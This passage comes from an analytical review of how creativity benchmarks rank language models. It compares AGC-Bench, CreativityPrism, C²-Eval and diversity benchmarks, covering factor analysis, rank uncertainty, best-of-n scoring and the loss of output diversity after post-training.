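Resampling a benchmark's questions cannot show whether a different benchmark would rank models differently. For example, when Beaty and colleagues cut AGC-Bench's sample from 50 items per dataset to ten, the new ranking correlated with the full one at 0.99. The choice of items therefore makes almost no difference to that ranking.

The ranking of 80 of the models on the five tasks in AGC-Human correlated with their AGC-Bench ranking at only 0.56. Mistral's small Ministral 8B rose from 69th on AGC-Bench to third on AGC-Human, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. The two sets use different scoring methods, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a very narrow margin of error on AGC-Bench would do little to help a reader predict a model's place on AGC-Human.

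In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini predict a model's rank on a new task from its rank intervals on existing tasks. They sort the lower ends and the upper ends of these intervals, then discard some of the most extreme values on each side. The remaining values give the predicted range. With nine tasks, the method has to allow at least a 20% chance of error from the choice of task alone. Even at that level it cannot discard anything, so the range runs from the model's best plausible rank on any task to its worst. Lowering that error to 5% takes at least 39 tasks.

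The guarantee also requires the new task to come from the same population as the old ones. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that are easy to set and score rather than sampling creative work at random, so even a range based on 39 tasks might not hold for writing a novel.

### Average answers or best answers

Most rankings use the average score of a model's answers. A user who asks for many answers and keeps only the best may prefer a different model. In the plastic-bottle study, Haase and colleagues looked at the top 1% of responses, those with an average originality of at least 4.36. Grok 4.1 wrote 66 of them, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 35, and the other ten models together wrote fewer than 20. By average score, Gemini ranked first and Grok third.

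Most of Grok's exceptional responses probably came from one prompt. Its average on the "most creative person" prompt was 4.39, which is above the threshold, so more than half of its 100 responses to that prompt should qualify. On the plain prompt, it averaged 3.52, compared with 4.03 for Gemini. Grok's lead in the top 1% therefore reflects its reaction to one instruction more than a general ability to produce exceptional responses.

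The number of attempts can change how models rank even on a single prompt. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten should be about 1.54 standard deviations above its average, and the best of 100 about 2.51. The table applies this to the four models with the highest averages on a prompt that suggested drawing on fields such as art, survival and science fiction.

| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Expected best of 10 | Expected best of 100 |
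|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | **4.24** | 0.07 | **4.35** | 4.42 |
| Grok 4.1 | 4.11 | 0.14 | 4.33 | **4.46** |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.06 | 0.08 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| Qwen 3 235B, with reasoning | 4.03 | 0.17 | 4.29 | **4.46** |

Gemini leads on average, but Grok and Qwen catch up with more attempts because their scores vary more. These figures apply only if someone can identify the best response. If an imperfect scorer picks it, the winner's curse applies again, and the response with the highest score may be the one the scorer overrated most.

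Exceptional answers are also rare. In the 2025 study, only three of the 1,061 sets of unusual uses reached the top 10% of human scores, which is too few to rank 14 models. Haase and colleagues later recommended collecting at least 50 responses per prompt to measure how often a model gives exceptional ones.

In long-tail evaluation, Wang and colleagues calculate a model's average quality on the most unusual prompts in a benchmark, rather than looking for such answers, as the name might suggest. To find the unusual prompts, they split each text into overlapping runs of four words or word pieces and count the share that never appear in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They do this for the prompt and for all the models' answers to it, then combine the two results, so every model gets the same set of rare prompts.

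They justify this by defining creativity as novelty multiplied by quality. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.1 in quality on an ordinary prompt with a novelty of 0.2, and loses by 0.1 on a rare prompt with a novelty of 0.9. Their average quality across the two prompts is the same. After multiplying by novelty, A leads by 0.02 on the ordinary prompt and trails by 0.09 on the rare one, so B ranks higher.

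To test the idea, they ranked open-weight models on 15 benchmarks and compared the results with people's votes on creative writing in Arena. They sorted one set of creative-writing prompts into five groups, from the most ordinary to the rarest. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. τ was between 0.06 and 0.15 for the three most ordinary groups, and 0.39 and 0.33 for the two rarest. A τ of 0.39 means that about 70% of the pairs were in the same order.

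The full set of prompts gave a τ of 0.37, however, so the rare prompts matched human votes about as well as the whole benchmark. Their main advantage is that they need fewer answers. The pattern was weaker across different writing benchmarks, where the correlation between prompt rarity and agreement was only 0.26. Wang and colleagues caution that their measure captures rare wording rather than rare ideas. Because Arena's creative-writing ranking is so close to its overall one, good results on rare prompts may just reflect general ability.

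### A checklist for reporting a ranking

- Give the settings listed earlier in this section, and name the scorer and its version.
- Show each model's score on every task next to the overall score, with the number of prompts and answers.
- State the weights and the reason for them, and say which model would lead under other reasonable weights.
- Name the normalization method and list the models in the pool.
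- Give a range of plausible ranks for each model, and say whether it allows for new answers, new prompts or new tasks.
- Describe models as tied when the data cannot separate them.
- Correct the winner's score for luck, or measure it again on new prompts.
- Say whether the ranking uses average answers or the best of several, and how many attempts each model had.

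## Whether rank on one task predicts rank on another

A model's rank on one creative task predicts its rank on another well when the models compared range from weak to strong, but it does not reliably predict which of the leading models will come first.

The two largest studies of this question seem to contradict each other. CreativityPrism (Hou et al., posted October 2025, revised 2026) tested 17 models on eight tasks and concluded that strong results in one domain rarely carry over to another. AGC-Bench (Beaty et al., July 2026) tested 83 models on 67 text datasets and concluded that a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models in all six of its domains.

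How closely two rankings agree doesn't determine whether the same model leads both, as the KOMBINE tasks showed. In CreativityPrism, one model led all three domains even though the correlations were weak. The correlations in AGC-Bench were strong, but no model led all six domains.

Whether rank on one task predicts rank on another also depends on what counts as a different task. Wang and colleagues treat changes in tone, theme, wording or format as versions of the same task. A task is different if it has a new objective, such as solving a problem instead of writing a story, or if it draws on a new field of knowledge. By this rule, stories about dragons and stories about dentists are one task, so similar rankings on both are little evidence of whether the ranking would hold for code.

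### CreativityPrism: weak correlations and one leader

CreativityPrism groups its eight tasks into three domains:

- Divergent thinking includes the DAT, unusual uses for objects, and questions such as what would happen if people lost the ability to sleep.
- Creative writing includes the cue-word story, a *New Yorker*-style story based on a plot summary, and the continuation of a given opening line.
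- Logical reasoning includes NeoCoder and CreativeMath, which asks for a new solution to a math problem that already has known ones.

The tasks yield 17 measures, which make 136 pairs. For each pair, Hou and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the 17 models' scores.

| Pair of measures | Number of pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| From the same domain | 44 | 0.49 |
| From different domains | 92 | 0.34 |

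The difference is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.25, so the domains matter. But even within one domain the correlation is only 0.49, so a model's score on one measure is only a moderate guide to its score on another.

Some of the measures are too coarse to rank many models. Each model wrote only 12 stories from plot summaries, so one more good story raises a score by 0.08. Eight of the ten smaller models scored zero for perspective and voice, so that measure cannot separate those eight.

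Measures of novelty agreed least, and some pairs had negative correlations. One measure of surprise in short stories correlated at −0.25 with the novelty of programs in NeoCoder. Hou and colleagues attribute this to each task measuring novelty against a different reference.

The NeoCoder measure, as used here, also has a flaw. It counts new techniques even in programs that don't work, so a model that writes nonsense can get a perfect novelty score. Some of the negative correlations probably come from weak models that fail in unusual ways. CreativeMath avoids this problem by checking that a solution is correct before counting it as novel.

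The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for six of the 17 models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Divergent thinking | Creative writing | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.768 (1) | 0.571 (1) | 0.726 (1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.765 (2) | 0.507 (4) | 0.612 (6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.753 (3) | 0.438 (6) | 0.655 (3) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.736 (4) | 0.385 (10) | 0.554 (8) |
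| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 (6) | 0.518 (3) | 0.682 (2) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.672 (12) | 0.424 (7) | 0.278 (16) |

DeepSeek V3 came first in every domain, but it led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 0.003 in divergent thinking. The main results come from a single run of each model, so the order of those two could easily change in another run. DeepSeek V3's overall lead is more secure. Hou and colleagues combined the measures in four ways, using either scores or ranks and weighting either tasks or measures equally, and it came first each time.

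With correlations this weak, a model can rank high on one task and much lower on another. Qwen2.5 72B ranked just behind three large commercial services in divergent thinking but tenth in creative writing. OLMo 2 13B, a small open model, was seventh in writing and second to last in reasoning.

### AGC-Bench: 67 datasets in six domains

To build AGC-Bench, Beaty and colleagues screened 3,101 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found 497 creativity benchmarks. An AI coding agent helped convert some of these to a common format, and people checked the results. The first release includes 78 datasets. The main analysis uses 67 of them, including six of the nine tasks in the original version of CreativityPrism.

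The six domains are brainstorming, problem solving, STEM (science and technical subjects), stories, figurative language and humor. In one problem-solving task, the model explains how to open a jammed metal desk drawer with items that include a hand towel, a paint roller and an ice cube tray. In a humor task, it writes a witty observation about everyday life in the style of the Reddit forum r/Showerthoughts. In a figurative-language task, it turns a plain sentence, such as "I wrestled with this decision for years", into a metaphor.

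Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first overall, followed by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Other models led the domain rankings. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but was outside the top five in every other domain and ranked tenth overall. Claude Opus 4.6 Fast, sixth overall, led figurative language by a wide margin. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B ranked ninth overall but was in the top five for STEM, figurative language and humor.

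Second and 11th place differ by only 0.13 standard deviations in overall score. Claude Opus 4.6 Fast ranked eight places above Claude Opus 4.6. If these are the same model served at different speeds, as the names suggest, the gap reflects chance or differences in setup.

### How factor analysis finds a general ability

Beaty and colleagues used factor analysis to test whether a single ability could explain the scores in all six domains. Psychologists developed the method more than a century ago to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Researchers use it to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce the correlations in the data.

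With one factor, each model's score in a domain has two parts:

domain score = loading × general factor + part specific to the domain

All the scores are in standard deviations. The loading is the correlation between the domain and the general factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two domains is the product of their loadings:

correlation between domains 1 and 2 = loading₁ × loading₂

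Two domains that each have a loading of 0.9 therefore correlate at 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of a domain's variation that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.9 leaves 19% for everything else, including domain-specific skills and luck.

A factor's strength is its eigenvalue, the amount of variation it accounts for, counting each domain's variation as 1. The eigenvalues for six domains therefore add up to 6. If the domains were unrelated, each factor would have an eigenvalue of about 1. If all six gave the models identical scores, the first factor would have an eigenvalue of 6 and the others 0.

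In AGC-Bench, the first eigenvalue was 4.89, and dividing it by the six domains gives the headline figure of 81.5%. None of the other five eigenvalues was above 0.47. Random data always contain some accidental correlation, so Beaty and colleagues also ran the analysis on 1,000 tables of random numbers. The first eigenvalue was below 1.53 in 95% of them, so chance cannot explain a value of 4.89. The loadings ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, so every domain correlates strongly with the general factor.

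If every pair of domains had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 5r. An eigenvalue of 4.89 therefore implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between domains, compared with 0.34 for CreativityPrism's measures from different domains.

### How well the factor holds up

Beaty and colleagues repeated the analysis with parts of the data removed or adjusted. The table shows the share of variation the first factor explained each time.

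| Analysis | Domains | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 6 | 81.5% |
| After removing the part that a reasoning test predicts | 6 | 76.8% |
| Only datasets scored with formulas (40) | 5 | 73.6% |
| Only datasets scored by AI judges (23) | 5 | 85.5% |
| Without the stories domain | 5 | 81.4% |

They also drew 60 of the 83 models at random 500 times, and the share stayed between about 79% and 84% in 95% of the draws.

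The general factor therefore does not come from one domain, one scoring method or a few unusual models. It is strongest in the datasets scored by AI judges, perhaps because the judges share a taste that raises the same models' scores in every domain.

The check on scoring methods produced a single factor in each set of datasets, but this does not show that the two factors are the same. One could mostly reflect giving correct answers, and the other writing in a style that AI judges like.

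Each random draw of 60 models has roughly the same proportions of weak and strong models as the full 83. The draws therefore show that the factor does not depend on particular models, but not whether it would be as strong among the 15 best.

### Averaging makes domains agree more

Hou and colleagues correlated single measures, while Beaty and colleagues first averaged about 11 datasets in each domain and then correlated the averages. A single measure reflects general ability, but also luck and the quirks of one task. Averaging cancels much of the luck and many of the quirks but preserves the general ability.

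A standard formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose that two measures from the same domain correlate at w, and two from different domains at b. If a researcher averages k measures in each domain, the averages correlate at:

r = k × b / (1 + (k − 1) × w)

The table applies it to CreativityPrism's figures, with w = 0.494 and b = 0.341. This is an illustrative calculation that neither team made.

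| Measures averaged in each domain | Correlation between the domains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.63 |
| Very many | 0.69 |

The same data can therefore give a correlation of 0.34 or 0.63, depending on how much the researcher averages before comparing.

Across the 17 models in CreativityPrism, creative writing scores correlate with divergent thinking at 0.68 and with logical reasoning at 0.62, and divergent thinking correlates with logical reasoning at 0.65. Hou and colleagues do not report these correlations, but the correlations follow from the published domain averages. A factor analysis of the three domain scores would give a first factor that explains about 77% of the variation. That share is higher because there are only three domains, and six domains with the same correlations would give about 71%. The 77% is still close to the 81.5% in AGC-Bench, although the two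 studies drew nearly opposite conclusions.

Averaging does not remove the whole difference. Even with very many measures, the correlation would rise only to 0.69, below the 0.78 in AGC-Bench. The choice of tasks may explain some of the rest, because one of CreativityPrism's three domains is programming and mathematics, while several of AGC-Bench's six involve short imaginative writing.

A researcher who has tested models on one story task and wants to predict their results on one coding task can expect a figure of about 0.34. The higher figures apply to someone who has averaged many tasks in one field and wants to predict an average over many tasks in another.

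### Strong and weak models in one pool

Mixing weak and strong models raises the correlation between tasks, because the weak ones do badly at nearly everything. The correlation then mostly reflects the gap between the two groups, even if the order within each group changes from task to task.

CreativityPrism tested seven large hosted models and ten models small enough to run locally. The large models averaged 0.500 in creative writing and 0.648 in logical reasoning, compared with 0.320 and 0.406 for the small ones. They also led in divergent thinking, by 0.731 to 0.664. Hou and colleagues say this lead offers no significant advantage, but it was significant in their own statistical test (p = 0.004).

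The correlation between creative writing rank and logical reasoning rank, calculated from the published scores, is 0.67 across all 17 models and −0.37 among the ten small models. With only ten models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that a better writing rank predicts a better reasoning rank within that group. The two OLMo models rank highest of the ten in writing and lowest in reasoning.

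This calculation is also illustrative, not a result from the study, and shows how far the effect could reduce the agreement in AGC-Bench. If two domains each have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor and scores follow a bell curve, the domains correlate at 0.81 across all the models.

Now keep only the top 18% on the general factor, which is 15 models out of 83. Their general ability varies much less, since all of them are strong, and its variance falls from 1 to about 0.21. The part specific to each domain keeps its variance of 0.19, because selecting on general ability does not affect it. The correlation among the selected models is:

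r = (0.81 × 0.21) / (0.81 × 0.21 + 0.19) ≈ 0.47

Among the leaders, nearly half of the remaining variation comes from general ability and slightly more than half from strengths specific to one domain, although the domains and the general factor have not changed. General ability's actual share in AGC-Bench could be higher or lower, because the benchmark's scores do not follow a perfect bell curve.

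Under the same assumptions, a model whose general ability is two standard deviations higher than another's scores higher in a given domain more than 99% of the time. If the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, it does so only about 61% of the time. A strong general factor can therefore make it easy to predict that GPT-5.4 will beat a weak model, but leave it uncertain whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 will write better jokes.

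This explains how AGC-Bench can have a strong factor and still have different leaders in several domains. It is also consistent with CreativityPrism having a single leader. DeepSeek V3 led by enough in writing and reasoning to stay first despite some shifts in relative performance, and it led narrowly in divergent thinking. Leading every domain is also easier with three domains than with six.

### Four tasks and two leaders

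A third benchmark, C²-Eval, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (October 2025) and tested 13 models on four text tasks: trivia questions, programming problems, short stories and ideas for solving practical problems with household objects. Each task's score is the average of usefulness, originality and surprise, each rated from 0 to 100. The table lists the five models with the highest combined scores.

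| Model | Combined | Short answers | Code | Stories | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 58.3 | 36.1 | **64.1** | **84.6** | 48.4 |
| o4-mini | 57.7 | **37.3** | 58.9 | 77.2 | **57.4** |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.5 | 32.9 | 55.5 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 54.3 | **37.3** | 56.4 | 77.9 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.3 | **37.3** | 49.9 | 71.1 | 43.1 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 235B led on code and stories, while OpenAI's o4-mini led on ideas and tied for first on short answers. He et al. suggest that Qwen3 does better on long answers and o4-mini on short ones. Four tasks are too few to test this, and code and stories differ from short answers and ideas in many ways besides length.

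Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the story and idea rankings is 0.86 across all 13 models but only 0.30 among these five. Five models is a very small sample, but the restricted-range calculation also predicts a lower correlation.

The short-answer task adds little evidence about creativity. Its originality score counts how many different clusters of correct answers a model gives, but a trivia question usually has one right answer, so the score mostly reflects differences in wording. Surprise is 100 minus the model's stated confidence in its correct answers, so an underconfident model gains points. Among the three models tied at an overall score of 37.3, QwQ answered 70.4% of the questions correctly and Claude 84.6%, but QwQ made up the difference on originality and surprise.

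### Creativity or general capability

A single factor shows that some common cause, or several that occur together, affects all six domains, but the cause need not be creativity. Better models tend to be larger, more recent and better at following instructions, and any of these could raise scores in every domain.

Beaty and colleagues compared the overall AGC-Bench score with two tests meant to represent two parts of human intelligence, fluid reasoning and knowledge. They measured fluid reasoning, the ability to work out new problems, with 500 letter puzzles. In each puzzle, a model has to spot how one string of letters changed and apply the same rule to another. The puzzles use shuffled alphabets so that a model cannot rely on familiar sequences. They measured knowledge with MMLU-Pro. The table gives the rank correlations of these and other measures with AGC-Bench.

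| Compared with AGC-Bench | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles | 82 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57 | 0.62 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 74 | 0.77 |
| Total parameters, open-weight models only | 42 | 0.69 |
| Parameters active at one time, same models | 42 | 0.37 |

They conclude that creativity is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from both. The correlations of 0.55 and 0.62 support this, since each test alone leaves most of the variation in creativity unexplained. Model size also explains only part of the variation. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, and the link between size and creativity is weaker when only those parameters are counted.

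The strongest evidence against a creativity factor separate from general ability is in the AGC-Bench paper's appendix. AGC-Bench has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and work as an agent. That is about as high as the average correlation between AGC-Bench's own domains. The published check on the factor removes only the part that the letter puzzles predict. Removing the part that the broader index predicts would be a harder test, and the factor might shrink considerably.

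AGC-Bench's scoring also makes this explanation plausible. For 58 of its 78 datasets, it uses formulas such as the share of exact matches or the overlap with a reference answer. These formulas give higher scores to expected answers, which require competence more than novelty.

Beaty and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that AGC-Bench measures creativity specifically. First, instructions to be creative raised scores more than reasoning did, but this result comes from the AGC-Human tasks, which rank models quite differently from AGC-Bench. Second, when 74 models rated a separate set of 1,862 answers that people had already rated, models with higher AGC-Bench scores gave ratings closer to the human ones. The correlation was 0.66, and it fell to 0.34 after the researchers accounted for reasoning and knowledge. This supports their view, although recognizing a creative answer is a different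 skill from producing one.

### People are less consistent than models

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether human creativity is one ability or many. Someone who writes good poems may have few ideas about engineering. Questionnaires on people's creative activities usually find moderate correlations between fields, along with large differences specific to each field.

After removing invalid answers, Beaty and colleagues compared 201 people with 80 models on the five AGC-Human tasks: thinking of unusual uses for objects, answering scientific questions, proposing designs, completing metaphors and writing short stories.

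They measured generality with Cronbach's α, which shows how consistently a set of tasks ranks the same participants. It is near 1 if the tasks agree closely and near 0 if they have nothing in common. For k tasks with an average correlation of r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The models had a significantly higher α than the people (0.64 versus 0.42, p = 0.028). If these figures cover the five tasks, as the comparison implies, the average correlation between two tasks is about 0.26 for models and 0.13 for people. Creativity is more general in the models than in people, but a model's score on one of these tasks is still a weak guide to its score on another.

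The 0.26 is also much closer to CreativityPrism's 0.34 for single measures than to the 0.78 between AGC-Bench's domains, so Beaty and colleagues also found weak links when they compared single tasks. But the five tasks are scored differently from most of AGC-Bench, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

The comparison with people has limits. Volunteers get tired or lose interest, and may try harder on a story than on a metaphor, which makes their results less consistent for reasons unrelated to ability. The models share much of their training data and many training methods, so they may differ from one another in fewer ways than people do.

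The most creative person still outscored the best model, Kimi K2 0905, averaging 0.65 against its 0.53. As a use for a brick, that person suggested a prop for a class about updating devices on time, while Kimi K2 0905 suggested a gavel for silencing interruptions in Zoom meetings. Its newer relative Kimi K2.5, which led problem solving on AGC-Bench, ranked 75th of the 80 models on this task.

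## Why a model leads on one task and trails on another

Chance, the wording of a prompt and the tastes of AI judges account for some changes in rank. Researchers have proposed other causes, including the difficulty of the requirements, how developers train their models, and the texts that scorers use to decide what counts as novel. The evidence for these causes varies in strength, and some are still conjecture. Experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same provide stronger evidence than correlations across existing models, because those models differ in many ways at once.

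### Harder requirements

If failed answers score zero, a model's average score is the average originality of its passing answers multiplied by its pass rate. A harder task can therefore reverse the order of two models, even if neither becomes more or less original, by lowering one model's pass rate more than the other's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of passing answers | 0.5 | 0.8 |
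| Pass rate on the easy task | 95% | 85% |
| Score on the easy task | 0.475 | **0.68** |
| Pass rate on the hard task | 60% | 30% |
| Score on the hard task | **0.30** | 0.24 |

Model B leads when its pass rate is more than 62.5% (0.5/0.8) of model A's. It leads on the easy task, where its pass rate is 89% of A's, and trails on the hard task, where it is only 50%.

The results in KOMBINE fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first place on association and analogy to seventh on blending, mainly because fewer of its blends pass. But blending differs from the other two tasks in more than difficulty, so this evidence is only correlational.

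CS4 comes closer to an experiment because it uses the same story ideas with seven to 39 constraints. OLMo Instruct led six small models with seven constraints but fell behind Gemma and Mistral with 39. This is good evidence that adding requirements can change how models rank. But CS4 does not score originality, so it cannot show whether a more original model loses its lead as model B does.

A requirement that every model meets cannot change the ranking. All 15 models that Nakajima and colleagues tested on the CDAT passed its check for relevance to the cue, so their order depended only on novelty.

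### Post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers its developer wants. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the DAT, collecting 40 lists of ten words from each.

| Model | DAT score, base → tuned | Different words, base → tuned | Most repeated word after tuning |
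|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 → 84.0 | 341 → 13 | basket (40 of 40 lists) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 → 87.6 | 331 → 236 | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 → 76.1 | 298 → 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 → 81.2 | 351 → 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 → 77.9 | 159 → 99 | silence (35) |
| Average | 77.4 → 81.4 | 296 → 97 | |

The evidence is stronger for the fall in variety than for the gain in score. Variety fell in all five pairs, and a paired t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.03. For the gain in score, the p-value is about 0.2. Qwen's score fell, and without Gemma the average gain shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.8.

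The same change to a model can raise its rank on one task and lower it on another. Suppose a base model has ten possible ideas for a prompt, one rated 8 and nine rated 5, and is equally likely to give each one. Post-training then raises the chance of the best idea to 91% and lowers the chance of each other idea to 1%. A single answer has an expected rating of 5.3 from the base model and 7.7 from the tuned model. But ten answers contain an average of 6.5 different ideas from the base model and only 1.9 from the tuned model. The tuned model ranks higher if the researcher scores one answer at a time, and lower if the researcher counts different ideas.

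The comparison is close to an experiment because each pair starts from the same trained parameters. However, the base models received the DAT prompt as a text to complete, so the change in prompt format could explain part of the difference.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of output diversity through the stages of training of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage. They collected 16 answers to every prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between the answers.

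Two of the versions were trained in three stages. They imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. A third group of models skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

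| Version | Imitating examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

On stories, the finished Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their diversity but won about half of the comparisons.

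Whether the tuned Think model ranks as more or less diverse than the base model depends on the measure. Its stories used more varied wording than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23 on a measure of different word sequences), but they were much closer to one another in meaning (0.20 against 0.54 in embedding distance).

The two finished models, Think and Instruct, swapped places on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when they were given more attempts. Think solved 87.7% of the problems on the first attempt and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's extra attempts being nearly identical. The gap at 16 attempts is only about four problems.

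Post-training clearly reduced diversity in Olmo 3, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which part of it was responsible, because they did not vary the training data on its own and the Instruct version started from a partly trained copy of Think. Their results also do not explain the differences between commercial models, all of which have had post-training. Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of these models, so the idea that different post-training changes the order of the leading models remains conjecture.

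### Capability and repetition

More capable models also tend to repeat themselves more, according to two benchmarks of variety across repeated answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended prompt from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style and ideas. Within a single model, answers to the same prompt usually had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

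*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on prompts with many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" or a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. The models gave less varied answers than human writers did, and larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family.

NoveltyBench groups answers that are equivalent for the user and counts the groups. Its other score also accounts for quality, and answers that repeat an earlier one add nothing to it. Like CREATE, NoveltyBench has a patience setting p, which *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as the chance that a user asks for another answer after each one.

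The choice of p can change which model leads. Suppose model A gives the same riddle, of quality 8, three times, and model B gives three different riddles of quality 5. With p at 0.8, A scores 8 and B scores 5 + 4 + 3.2 = 12.2. With p at 0.2, A scores 8 and B scores 5 + 1 + 0.2 = 6.2.

Schapiro and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU-Pro scores tended to have lower diversity scores. The correlation was −0.59 on the Hivemind benchmark and a weak −0.32 on NoveltyBench. The NoveltyBench correlation may be weaker partly because that benchmark also gives credit for quality, so a capable model earns more from each new answer. The pattern also doesn't hold within every model family. On NoveltyBench, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 4.63, 3.93 and 3.77, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini (3.27 against 3.11).

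A model can lead on writing and trail on variety. GPT-4o scored 1484 on EQ-Bench's creative writing test and Llama 3.1 8B scored 840, but Llama scored higher on NoveltyBench, with 3.76. This evidence is correlational, and more capable models also tend to be newer and larger and to have had different post-training.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of the similarity is real repetition. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, which have a median similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic, length and style.

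Between 20% and 32% of these pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used for very similar answers. In their study, 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than the original baseline suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time appeared to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had an AI model label the comparison in each. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The models concentrate heavily on one idea, but they also produce many rarer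 ones.

Embedding similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A model could therefore move up the Hivemind ranking by varying its phrasing while repeating its ideas, or move down by expressing different ideas in a uniform style.

Variety also depends on the prompt. In the same study, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the AI model could classify. Asking models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, reduced that share to about 35% but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 did not regain its diversity when they turned off its reasoning, and concluded that changes at the time of use are not enough. They did not test reworded prompts, so the two results are compatible.

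### What developers train for

Hou and colleagues suggest that models do best on the tasks their developers emphasize. In CreativityPrism, the large hosted models had a bigger lead over the small ones in writing and logical reasoning than in divergent thinking. The technical reports for all the large models cover coding and mathematics. Most developers also tested writing or included creative writing or role-playing in post-training, but none gave special attention to divergent thinking.

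Hou and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they cannot test it with their data because technical reports describe only part of a model's training, and the large models differ from the small ones in size as well as training. The gap may also be narrower in divergent thinking because its tasks are short and require less knowledge and planning.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) compared models on general creativity and on scientific ideas, and their ranking changed between the two. OpenAI's newer models improved strongly on general creativity but seemed to level off on scientific ideas, while Anthropic's models did better on scientific ideas than on general creativity. These differences fit the hypothesis that a company's training affects which tasks its models do well on, but they do not prove it, because each company's choice of data, model sizes or default style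 could also cause them.

Some models in the Olmo 3 study had reinforcement learning for only one kind of task, and none of these had rewards for creative writing. Their stories were no better than the base model's, but their training also did little for mathematics. They solved between 49.8% and 61.0% of a set of school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The experiment therefore cannot show that training on mathematics improves mathematics but not stories.

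Reinforcement learning affected diversity differently depending on what it rewarded. The model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while the models rewarded for working code kept 88%. A developer that concentrates on code might therefore reduce its model's variety on other tasks, though the evidence comes from one small model.

### New compared with what

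Hou and colleagues point out that a scorer can judge quality from an answer alone and diversity from a model's own set of answers, but novelty requires an outside comparison set. The Creativity Index uses web text for this, CreativeMath uses known solutions, and KOMBINE uses other models' answers.

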